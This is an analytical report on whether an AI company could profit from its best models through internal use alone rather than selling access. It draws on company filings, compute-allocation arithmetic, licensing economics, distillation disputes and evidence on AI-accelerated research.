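# Whether an AI firm could profit from a capability lead through internal use alone

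## What it would mean to profit by internal use alone

An AI company would profit by internal use alone if it sold nobody access to its models and made its money by using them itself. It might have a model work on the company's own research, trade securities based on the model's forecasts, or start businesses that the model largely operates. The companies with the strongest models currently sell access, and that revenue pays for most of what they do.

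### How AI companies earn money now

Selling access means letting outsiders run a model for a fee. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for an app such as ChatGPT. Businesses more often pay by use. Their software sends text to the model and gets text back, and the AI company bills by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by use, according to Herrera and Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), which draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its revenue comes from enterprise services, consumer subscriptions, metered access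 and, since early 2026, advertising, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI广告业务上线约200天 年化营收规模突破10亿美元* (2026).

The largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in those six months on computing for its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, so about four-fifths of the computing bill already went on work inside the company. That figure does not separate training runs and experiments from the everyday running of finished models, and customers' fees covered it. Still, it suggests that a company that is its own main user would be less unusual than it sounds.

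Selling access to a model also lets rivals copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies distill their own models to get cheap versions of expensive ones. A rival can distill another firm's model by buying access, asking it a great many questions and training on the answers. If the firm only uses the model internally, rivals can't buy the access they need to do this.

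### Why a model can work inside a company before anyone can buy it

Developers first pretrain a model, a long and costly stage in which it learns to predict text. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, test it, and build the filters and servers needed to serve paying customers. Staff can start using the model well before this work is finished. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request internally, and that an internal system can have permissions no customer gets, such as the ability to launch training runs.

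The gap between building a model and releasing it can be long. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects other cases. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and released it in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases are old for the field, but the practice has continued. The 2026 update to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies appear to have used before release.

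OpenAI spent six months before the GPT-4 release on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Such delays don't amount to a plan to withhold models, but they show that a company regularly has a few months in which only it can run its best model. The argument for internal use is that the company could extend those months or profit from them.

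### Lead, withholding, secrecy

A *capability lead* is the time rivals would need to match what a company's best model can do today. Months are a better unit here than test scores because the company has only that long to profit from its lead. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found in spring 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anybody can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

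Both figures compare groups of companies, so the first company's lead over the second is probably shorter than either figure. Both also compare released models, so they could overstate or understate the lead. A company that holds a model back has a longer lead than its public products suggest, unless its rivals are also holding models back.

*Internal use* means running a model only for the company's own staff, projects and subsidiaries. Stix and colleagues, and Kwon and Casper after them, define "internal deployment" in much the same way, as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition. It proposes to count any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, whether or not the public can buy the same model, and to call the exclusive ones "unreleased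 models". That change is sensible for overseeing AI companies, since a model with access to the company's own code is a concern either way. The question of profit still requires the word "exclusively", because a company that also sells the model it uses gives the same tool to its customers, including any rival that buys access.

Under *full withholding*, a company sells no access to any current model and earns its income from internal use. Under *partial withholding*, it sells weaker or older models and keeps the best one for itself. Partial withholding is a much smaller step, but it still costs revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. A company that sold only older models than that would put most of its sales at risk, at least while rivals kept selling newer ones.

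*Secrecy* means outsiders don't know that a capability exists, and *exclusivity* means they can't use it. A company that announces a model but declines to sell it has exclusivity without secrecy. A company has secrecy without exclusivity when a model it sells has an ability that no customer has noticed. Exclusivity protects earnings from competition, while secrecy keeps rivals from learning what is possible and regulators from taking an interest. Secrecy is easier for a company with no customers because, as Kwon and Casper observe, a product on the market produces user reports, press coverage and outside research, while a system used only internally produces none of these.

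### Three senses of profit

Profit can mean that the model's work brings in more cash this year than the firm spends on compute, wages and everything else. It can also mean a higher company value, as investors bid up the shares, or a position that earns money later, such as a research lead that becomes a drug or a better model after two years.

A company can have positive cash flow and report a loss in the same period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 while its accounts showed a loss of about $80 billion. The loss arose because Anthropic's stock had risen in value, which forced the company to revalue notes it had issued to investors.

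Of the three positions, the one that pays later is the hardest to check, because a company can describe any loss as an investment. AI companies also talk about it most. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and reads the prospectus as predicting that the business will lose to its rivals without it. But if a company keeps a model internal for a year, uses it to build a better one, and then sells access to the better one, it has only postponed selling, however much it earns. To profit by internal use *alone*, it would have to earn the later money from something other than access to a model.

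### Four cases at the edge

A company that sells a model only to customers it has selected, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos, is still selling access, because the customers pay to use the model and choose what it works on. The company gives up some revenue to control who its customers are.

Internal use is harder to define when a company sells what its model produces. If the model designs a drug and the company sells the drug, that is internal use, because the patient never runs the model. Meta's TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests for Instagram and Facebook, is another example from Stix and colleagues, since the public uses the apps but not the tool. But a "research service" that takes a client's questions and returns the model's answers is in effect selling access to the model. A workable test for selling access is whether an outsider chooses the model's inputs and receives its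 outputs. An outsider who does both can also collect the material for distillation, so the company loses its exclusivity.

Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that has said its one product will be a safe superintelligence, sells no access to anything. Stix and colleagues infer that the models it builds before then will very likely stay inside the company. It comes closer to full withholding than any other AI laboratory, but this meets only half of the definition. The other half is that the firm supports itself through internal use, which withholding alone does not establish. Money from investors may reflect a higher company value, but it is not earnings from a model.

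A trading firm that trains its own forecasting models but doesn't sell them meets the whole definition. This example shows that internal use can be profitable in at least one industry, but not that it is more profitable than selling, since a narrow model for forecasting prices would not have had a mass market. An AI company that stopped selling a general model would give up much more revenue.

### The argument in five premises

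Laid out in order, the case for full withholding runs as follows.

1. **The lead is real and lasts long enough.** The company's best model does valuable things that rivals' models cannot, for as long as it takes to earn from them. "Using the model to speed up the company's own research" examines whether internal use can itself lengthen the lead.
2. **Using the model earns more than selling it.** "When using a model is worth more than selling it" sets out the choice, which turns on scarce compute. The sections on research, trading and businesses that run on the model then estimate the earnings.
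3. **The earnings arrive in time to pay the bills.** "Whether the computing could be paid for without customers" tests this.
4. **Funders and staff accept the plan.** The same section deals with funders, and "What employees and outside inspectors would find out" deals with staff.
5. **Outsiders cannot stop or copy it.** The section on employees and inspectors covers discovery and the law. "Selling weaker models while keeping the best one inside" covers copying by distillation.

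Unlike the other premises, premise 2 could fail and still leave internal use possible, though unattractive, because a company could earn less from internal use than it would from customers and still cover its costs. A failure of premise 3 would end the company. Satisfying one premise can also make another harder to satisfy. A short lead calls for quick earnings, which favours trading, but the largest promised gains come from research, which is slow to produce revenue. Partial withholding makes premises 3 and 4 easier to satisfy because customers keep paying, but it makes premise 5 harder because rivals can distil what the company still sells.

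### Who has made the argument

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave an early, rather offhand version of this idea at a StrictlyVC event in spring 2019, when the journalist Connie Loizos asked how the company meant to make money. According to *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), he said that OpenAI had never had revenue and had no plans for any. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, "we will ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, and Altman replied that he actually believed this would happen. *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (Levine, 2025) quotes nearly the same words and calls the interview famous.

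Altman's remark is vaguer than a plan for internal use, though people often treat it as one. He did not say that OpenAI would keep the system to itself. The system could reasonably have recommended selling subscriptions, which OpenAI decided to do without asking it.

Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, gave the first worked-out economic case of the three in April 2025. They argue that if a model can do the work of an AI company's own researchers, its scarcest and most valuable labour, the company could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions and speed up its progress dramatically. Revenue from selling access, they write, "may quickly pale" beside what internal use could achieve. They add that whoever is ahead can use the lead to get further ahead, so a company has reason to keep its best systems,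 and news of them, away from rivals until it has won.

The case bears mainly on premises 1 and 2 but gives no figures for either, estimating neither the sales forgone nor the compute that tens of millions of artificial researchers would use. The support for "winner takes all" also has a flaw. Stix and colleagues take the phrase from the International AI Safety Report, which used it to describe a market where training a model is expensive but answering one more query costs a few cents, so the leader can serve a huge number of users cheaply. That is a reason to sell as widely as possible, and Stix and colleagues need separate evidence that the winner would take all in the race they have in mind, where research advances speed up further research.

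Some AI researchers expect companies to behave as Stix and colleagues describe. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the point in *AI Researchers' Views*, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. One participant predicted that a company would never release its large base model, partly because rivals might distil it, but would distil it into cheaper models for customers. The sample is small, and predictions about what companies will do don't show that keeping models internal would be profitable.

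*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, makes the most direct case for internal use. It argues that AI companies have perhaps one more round of funding in which investors will tolerate losses. They cannot cut costs much without falling behind, and they cannot raise prices much because customers switch easily and open-source competitors catch up by distillation within six to 12 months. The essay concludes that the remaining options are to keep the models in-house and build "companies within the company", or to form partnerships with firms in industries such as pharmaceuticals and trading. It estimates that trading is worth about $200 billion a year.

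The essay also claims that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that hold it. Taken literally, this means that if one firm alone would earn V, n firms would earn V/n in total and V/n² each, so two firms would each earn a quarter of what one would earn alone. The essay does not derive this rule. Something like it is plausible in trading, where one firm's purchases use up the mispricing that another hoped to exploit. It is much less plausible for writing software or running a warehouse, where a second firm with the same tool does not make the first firm's tool work any worse, though competition may lower the prices both can charge.

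The essay's argument by elimination has weakened since it was written. Anthropic's positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 suggests that selling access can at least cover its costs, which the essay doubted. The essay's evidence that companies are already turning to internal use is also weak. It cites longer internal use before release, work with trading firms, Anthropic's purchase of the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio, and rumours that Safe Superintelligence trades in financial markets. The purchase is the firmest of these, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has earned a return on it.

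Altman has since said, on a podcast in December 2026, that limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself seemed more important to him than making sure "everybody gets to use the models before we use them for automated research" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). A binding rule requiring such access would prevent a company from profiting through internal research use alone, because it could not use a model for automated research until its customers and rivals had it too.

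## When using a model is worth more than selling it

For each unit of compute, a company can choose to run its model for its own staff or for a customer. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (2026) that if AI chips are always busy, as he expects, the real cost of serving a customer is the value of whatever else the chips could have done. Internal use alone is the extreme case, in which even the company's least valuable internal job earns more than any customer would bring in.

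### Splitting a fixed supply of compute

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and has already paid for them. It does the most valuable internal jobs first, so each further unit adds less. When q units are already in internal use, the next one adds 10 − 0.08q to profit, which is 10 for the first unit, 6 at the halfway point and 2 for the last. A unit that serves customers earns a margin of 4, which is the fee minus every cost except compute.

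The company does best by adding internal jobs until the next one is worth no more than a sale. That happens when 10 − 0.08q = 4, so it uses q = 75 units internally and sells the other 25.

| Units kept inside | Units sold | Earned inside | Earned from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 50 | 50 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 75 | 25 | 525 | 100 | 625 |
| 100 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |

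Keeping everything for internal use earns the company 25 less than it could have made, a loss of 4%. It becomes the most profitable choice only if the margin on sales drops to 2 or less, because the last unit used internally earns 2. The margin would drop that far if, for instance, each unit sold helped rivals enough to cost the company 2.

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the amount of compute. With 75 units or fewer, this company would sell nothing even at a margin of 4, because it would run out of compute before it ran out of internal jobs worth more than that. So full withholding makes most sense for a company that is short of compute. New data centres weaken the case for withholding unless the company finds good internal work as fast as it adds chips.

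The flat margin of 4 also makes full withholding look better than it is, because some customers will pay much more than others. Suppose instead that the first unit sold earns 8 and the margin falls by 0.08 with each unit after it. The best split is then 62.5 units used internally and 37.5 sold, for a total of 712.5. Keeping everything would earn the company about 16% less. Selling would have to do harm of 6 per unit, rather than 2, before the company should stop selling completely. Full withholding is not the best choice if even one customer will pay more than the least valuable internal job is worth.

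The rate at which the internal value falls is the hardest of these numbers to know. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he thinks the returns to research compute are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling adds about the same amount. In his stylised example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on serving customers, and the serving half supports $150 billion of revenue. Raising the research share from 50% to 70% gives only 1.4 times as much research compute. He thinks the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or paying for better engineers.

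If returns are strictly logarithmic, the marginal value of compute halves whenever the amount doubles. So if an even split is best for Amodei's company and it instead kept all its compute, the last unit would be worth half of what it earns from a customer. The outside margin would have to halve before the company stopped selling, the same drop, from 4 to 2, as in the example above.

Patel replied that even the diminished return on another genius could be high, and that a trillion dollars of compute is worth having if a competitor is buying a trillion. He has a point about races, where the value of research depends on what rivals are doing. But this is a reason to buy more compute, and it supports taking compute away from customers only if there is no more to buy.

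Anthropic's actual split is close to the one in the example. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Much of the research went into models that Anthropic meant to sell, so its value includes future sales, and the split doesn't show that Anthropic is close to internal use alone. A company that planned never to sell again would have to subtract those sales. If half of the internal value in the example came from later sales, never selling again would earn 300 instead of 600.

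### When the company can rent more compute

So far, every unit of compute the company used internally was one it couldn't sell to customers. A company that can rent more compute doesn't have to choose between the two. Suppose it owns none and can rent any amount at 3 per unit. It rents for its own use until the value of another unit, 10 − 0.08q, falls to 3, which happens at 87.5 units. It also rents a unit for each sale that earns more than 3. At a margin of 4, each sale leaves 1 after rent. Internal use then takes no compute from customers, and the company loses 1 for each unit it declines to sell.

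Harm from selling matters more when the company can rent compute, though. With the fixed supply, the company stopped selling when the harm reached 2 per unit. With compute at 3, any harm above 1 per unit is enough to stop it, because a sale has to cover the rent as well. So a company that can rent freely may still have reason to withhold its model, but the reason has to be that sales hurt it, not that it is short of chips.

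In 2026 the supply of compute is fixed in the short run but flexible over a few years. *AI大厂进入相互设防阶段* (Huxiu, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Google began limiting Meta's use of its Gemini models around March because Meta wanted more capacity than Google could provide. If Google has to ration a customer of that size, internal use displaces customers at least some of the time. But Amodei told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity this year and roughly tripling that annually. Anthropic alone may spend up to $567 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

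Companies have to order that capacity before they know how much customers will demand. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's view that even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. He says the company fixes its total compute first, and demand then determines how much is left for research. A company that bought too much would find internal use attractive simply because it had no customers for the excess, and it would only be limiting the loss from its mistake.

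### Selling to competitors

A firm's best reason to keep a model to itself is that a buyer would use it to compete with the firm. If a forecast earns one trader $1 million a year and a second trader gets it, the two bid against each other for the same mispriced shares, and together they might earn $500,000. Even if the second trader paid all their profit as a fee, the first would then make only $500,000.

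*Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999) works out when this logic holds for technology in general. It separates two effects of licensing, where a firm lets another firm use its technology for a fee. The "revenue effect" is the fee, and the "rent dissipation effect" is the profit the licensor loses because it has one more competitor. If each of N firms in a market earns π(N), and the licensor can charge the newcomer its entire profit, one more licence changes the licensor's income by 2π(N+1) − π(N).

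Numbers from a standard textbook market, in which firms sell identical goods and each chooses how much to produce, illustrate that formula. One firm alone earns 36, two earn 16 each, three earn 9 each and four earn 5.76 each. A lone firm that licenses a competitor earns 16 of its own and 16 in fees, so its income falls from 36 to 32. If there are already two firms with technologies of their own and one issues a licence, it earns 9 of its own and 9 in fees. Its income rises from 16 to 18 because its rival, which gets no fee and drops from 16 to 9, bears much of the loss. The rival therefore has reason to license too, and once both have done so each earns 11.52, less than the 16 each earned before either licensed.

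Among AI companies, then, a lone leader has the most to lose by selling to competitors. A company with close rivals is under pressure to sell, even though they would all gain if none of them sold. If a rival already sells something similar, refusing to sell protects little, because the customer can buy from the rival.

Arora and Fosfuri also find that research laboratories with no products of their own license more readily than established producers do. An AI company loses nothing by helping a drug company until it owns a drug business itself, which puts it in conflict with its customers.

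A company can refuse to sell to its competitors while still selling to others. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding-tool maker, from its top models, as the interviewer reminded Amodei in *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (Kantrowitz, 2025). According to Huxiu, Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Even so, direct rivals remain customers. Google barred most of its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for security reasons, but some teams at its DeepMind lab were still using it in April 2026.

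### What copying costs the seller

Rivals can get around a ban by hiding their identity. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that distillation lets a competitor acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

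In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They said that six Chinese companies had distilled American models, and that Moonshot had taken significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Thompson noted in June that Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos. If it first went on sale that month, Moonshot collected and used the data within about three months. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation.

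These accusations don't establish how much the copying hurts. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. The harm may also be shrinking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If the harm in the allocation example fell by 90%, from 2 per unit to 0.2, the company would go back to selling 22.5 of its 100 units. That assumes harm falls in proportion to the data collected, but a small amount of well-chosen data might be enough for a rival.

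The example's more serious flaw is that it counts harm for each unit sold. A hospital that uses the model honestly doesn't help rivals copy it, and a rival with enough working accounts can distill it however many hospitals buy it. Distillation therefore looks more like a fixed cost of being on the market at all. In the original example, selling adds 25 to the company's profit, so a fixed cost above 25 would lead it to withhold the model entirely. At 2 per unit, the harm from the same 25 units would have been 50. With a fixed cost, the company should either stay off the market or sell the full 25 units, because selling fewer wouldn't reduce the harm. If customers differ in what they will pay, the fixed cost would have to exceed 112.5 to justify withholding, so the threshold depends heavily on how much the best customers value the model.

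### Price competition among sellers

Sellers can also destroy the margin by undercutting one another. A participant in a 2024 forum discussion illustrated this with a simplified example. A company must spend $10 million to start selling, on things like misuse monitoring, a web interface and help manuals. A sole seller takes in $100 million. If several companies sell, the price falls to the cost of running the model, and each of them loses its $10 million. Each company would most like to be the only seller, but would prefer a market with no sellers to one with several. The companies might therefore all hold back, and punish any that started selling, without openly agreeing to do so.

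An outcome in which nobody sells is hard to make stable. If nobody else is selling, a company that starts selling clears $90 million, so it holds back only if it expects a punishment that would cost it more than that. Without punishment, one stable outcome is a single seller. In another, each company sells with some probability. With two companies, that probability is 90%, because each seller then has a 10% chance of being the only one and earning $100 million, which just covers the set-up cost. Both companies hold back only 1% of the time. With five companies, each sells about 44% of the time, and the market has no seller about 6% of the time. The participant who proposed the model also thought the no-seller outcome unlikely, partly because a rough version of the service might cost little to launch and partly because the first seller tends to keep its customers.

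The assumption that prices fall to cost is also doubtful. Amodei told Patel that he expects three or four large AI companies, as in cloud computing, with margins that are "not astronomical" but above zero, because entry is expensive and the models differ. Anthropic's accounts support this so far, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on computing for customers.

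Competition from open models could change that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a combined index, at 60% of the price. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15* of his industry newsletter, argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. If this competition cut the outside margin in the example from 4 to 2 and the internal curve stayed where it was, full withholding would become the best choice. But earnings from internal use would probably fall too, because cheap rival models would also help whoever competes with the company's own software or drugs.

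Selling a model has drawbacks besides lost margin, and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects them to grow. A company has to build filters and servers, deal with lawyers and publicity, and train the model for jobs its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This takes effort away from research, which sets a company back in a race even if the work costs little. Patel also thinks companies may fear a public or government reaction if each release visibly threatens more jobs.

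Firms may keep some models internal for reasons unrelated to profit. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies worry about releasing their most capable systems. Patel argues that a model too poorly controlled to release is even more dangerous when it is building its successor. If Patel is right, withholding the model doesn't avoid the risk, which also lowers the value of internal use.

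### Whether a narrow lead favours hoarding

In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026), the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued that whether a company should sell its models or build products with them depends on the length of its lead. He wrote that one or two companies with a long lead should sell their models at a high markup, while several companies that are roughly tied should sell products built on their models. A company with a narrow lead, as he judged OpenAI and Anthropic to have, may do best to "pull up the ladder" and use its best models to build products that competitors can't yet match.

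Research on licensing mostly suggests that a long lead favours keeping a technology in-house, while a narrow one favours selling it. In *On the Licensing of Innovations*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) model two competing firms and find that they won't license major innovations, while equally efficient firms will tend to license minor ones. In Arora and Fosfuri's account, a lone leader likewise has the least reason to license.

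The two views conflict less than they appear to, because they assume different customers. The licensing models assume that the company sells to competitors. Kantrowitz's advice that a company with a long lead should sell makes sense if most buyers are banks, hospitals and retailers that don't compete with it. These buyers have no good alternative, so the company can charge a high markup, and selling to them does it little harm. His advice that a company with a narrow lead should hoard assumes that it is "headed to a product battle anyway", so its customers are its future competitors. But if that is the reason to hoard, a long lead makes hoarding more attractive, since the company would have longer to win the battle.

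The claim about narrow leads is partly right. When a nearly equal model is on sale, customers won't pay much extra for the best one, so the company gives up less by withholding it. But Kantrowitz gives too little weight to how a narrow lead also makes internal use less valuable, by shortening the time in which the company's own products are better. Open models are only about four months behind, which leaves little time to build a product, launch it and win customers. The head start pays off only if those customers stay after rivals catch up. Large companies with complicated software often stay, but AI companies' customers have so far switched models fairly easily.

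Kantrowitz's evidence that companies are moving in this direction is also weaker than it looks. He cites Claude Code, Claude Design and a ChatGPT app that includes OpenAI's coding tool. In all three, an outsider instructs the model and receives its output, so they are ways of selling access. Finished accounting software written by a model would be a better example. He concedes that withholding the latest models from the public would probably demolish the revenue from metered access. He reports that Sam Altman disavowed the idea that week, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands".

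### What customers bring

An AI company might be better than its customers at everything and still gain by selling to them. Suppose one of its teams can add $10 million a year by improving models or $6 million by running warehouses. A logistics company's team can't improve models at all and adds $5 million by running warehouses. The AI company would run warehouses better, but it would lose $4 million a year for every team it moved there from improving models. It does better to leave the warehouses to the logistics company and charge for the model that helps run them.

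This is the standard argument from comparative advantage, and it supports selling access less than people tend to assume. It shows that the company should trade with others, but a company that keeps its model and sells medicines is already doing that. The example also relies on human teams being scarce. If the model can do the team's work, compute becomes the scarce input, and the question is again whether the last unit of compute earns more when the company uses it or when it sells access.

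Customers' knowledge is a better reason to sell. A hospital knows which of its records are unreliable and which delays cause deaths, and a builder knows which suppliers deliver late. Little of this is written down. When an AI company sells access, thousands of customers look for valuable uses at their own expense, and each pays for the ones that work. A company that relied on internal use would have to find those uses itself and would never hear about most of them.

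Patel argued to Amodei in their interview that if a bank or a drug maker doesn't want to use a data centre full of geniuses, the geniuses can start their own company. Amodei accepts that AI will spread through the economy very quickly, but not infinitely fast. A new drug company still has to run clinical trials, however clever its staff are.

Clinical trials are an example of what the economist David Teece calls complementary assets, the things a company needs besides its invention to earn from it. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, set out to explain why innovators often earn little while imitators and other firms do well. His main example is the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to make cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI invented it and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed far more training and servicing than they did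 for ordinary equipment, which General Electric and Technicare could provide but EMI couldn't. Those two companies copied the scanner's essential features and improved on them, and by 1978 EMI had lost the lead. In 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover.

Teece's advice implies that whether an AI company should sell its model to whoever owns the hospitals depends on how easily the model can be copied and how specialised the other assets are. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a later version of the paper, he recommends contracts such as licences when the invention is hard to copy and many suppliers can provide the other assets. When the invention is easy to copy and the other assets are specialised, he recommends owning those assets, if the company has the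 money and can get them before its imitators do. He adds that an innovator may be able to buy them cheaply before it announces the invention, an advantage of secrecy that a company gives up by selling its model.

Teece's framework gives different answers depending on how easy AI models are to copy. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply it to generative AI and find that patents protect models poorly, while unpublished details and the know-how of experienced staff protect them fairly well for now. They don't expect this to keep competitors out for long. The weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, and developers produced a series of improved variants within a month. By the end of that year, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

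But the leak didn't stop customers from adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues think complementary assets matter more than secrecy. The six they list are compute, the systems that serve a model to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and the improvement that comes from users' feedback. Because large AI companies control much of this, Azoulay and colleagues predict that a few firms will dominate the supply of models and that newcomers will mostly build applications on top of those firms' models.

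That prediction favours selling access, since these are largely the assets a company needs to make and sell models. If the company kept its models entirely to itself, its systems for serving millions of users would sit idle and it would get no more feedback from customers. The assets needed to earn income from a model in other industries belong to other companies, such as drug makers with trial sites and banks with depositors. Azoulay and colleagues also expect that incentives and the cost of reorganising will often hold AI back in fields such as farming and construction, and a better model doesn't remove those obstacles by itself.

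Uses of a model differ greatly in how much they need from outsiders. Bringing a medicine to market requires trials, approval and a sales force. Trading requires capital, market data and counterparties. AI research needs the least from outsiders, because the company already owns the chips, code and experimental results, and employs people who can tell whether an idea worked.

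## Using the model to speed up the company's own research

A company can use a new model for AI research as soon as the model runs, but research takes longer than any other internal use to make money. It mainly produces a better model, which the company still has to sell or use.

### How a model helps to build the next one

Researchers improve a model by picking an idea, writing code to test it, training a small model with the change, and comparing the result with what they had before. Ideas that work go into the next large training run. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's September 2026 report on how its researchers use AI, points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. The model usually helps as an agent, meaning it works through a task by itself, running code and reading the results as it goes.

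Writing code is the most established of these uses. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain, since more code isn't the same as more progress. In March it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

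A model can also run experiments. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without breaking the code. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the code about three times faster, and by April 2026 the figure was about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In a more open-ended test, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

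The model can also produce training data. It writes problems whose answers a program can check, attempts each one many times, and keeps the attempts that pass. The next model then trains on them. If the company keeps the model private, rivals cannot buy the same material. Finally, the company can use the model to cut the cost of running models, either by rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chips or by distilling a large model into a small one for routine jobs.

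Models are weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would have done next. The best model's choice beat the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, this doesn't mean the model has better judgement than its researchers. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote as of August.

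### Savings now and progress later

Research that lowers a company's running costs saves money immediately. The best-known figures come from AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then build on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that one resulting program, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another made a key calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

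These savings are large in dollars but small compared with what a leading company earns from customers. Anthropic spent $12.1 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, so a 0.7% saving would have been worth about $85 million. Over the same period, its sales exceeded the cost of computing for customers by about $13.9 billion. Even if AI had made all of the company's research computing free, the $9.7 billion saved would not have replaced that income. Withholding a model also forgoes some of the savings it could produce, because a company with no customers has no use for cheaper ways to serve them.

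Companies tend to spend saved compute on more research. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concludes that compute stays valuable when a company can't use it for its first choice. AI companies may not keep the whole benefit, however. If better methods let every chip do more valuable work, chip owners can charge more. Earlier in 2026, Todd thought in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices might already be rising, as this would predict.

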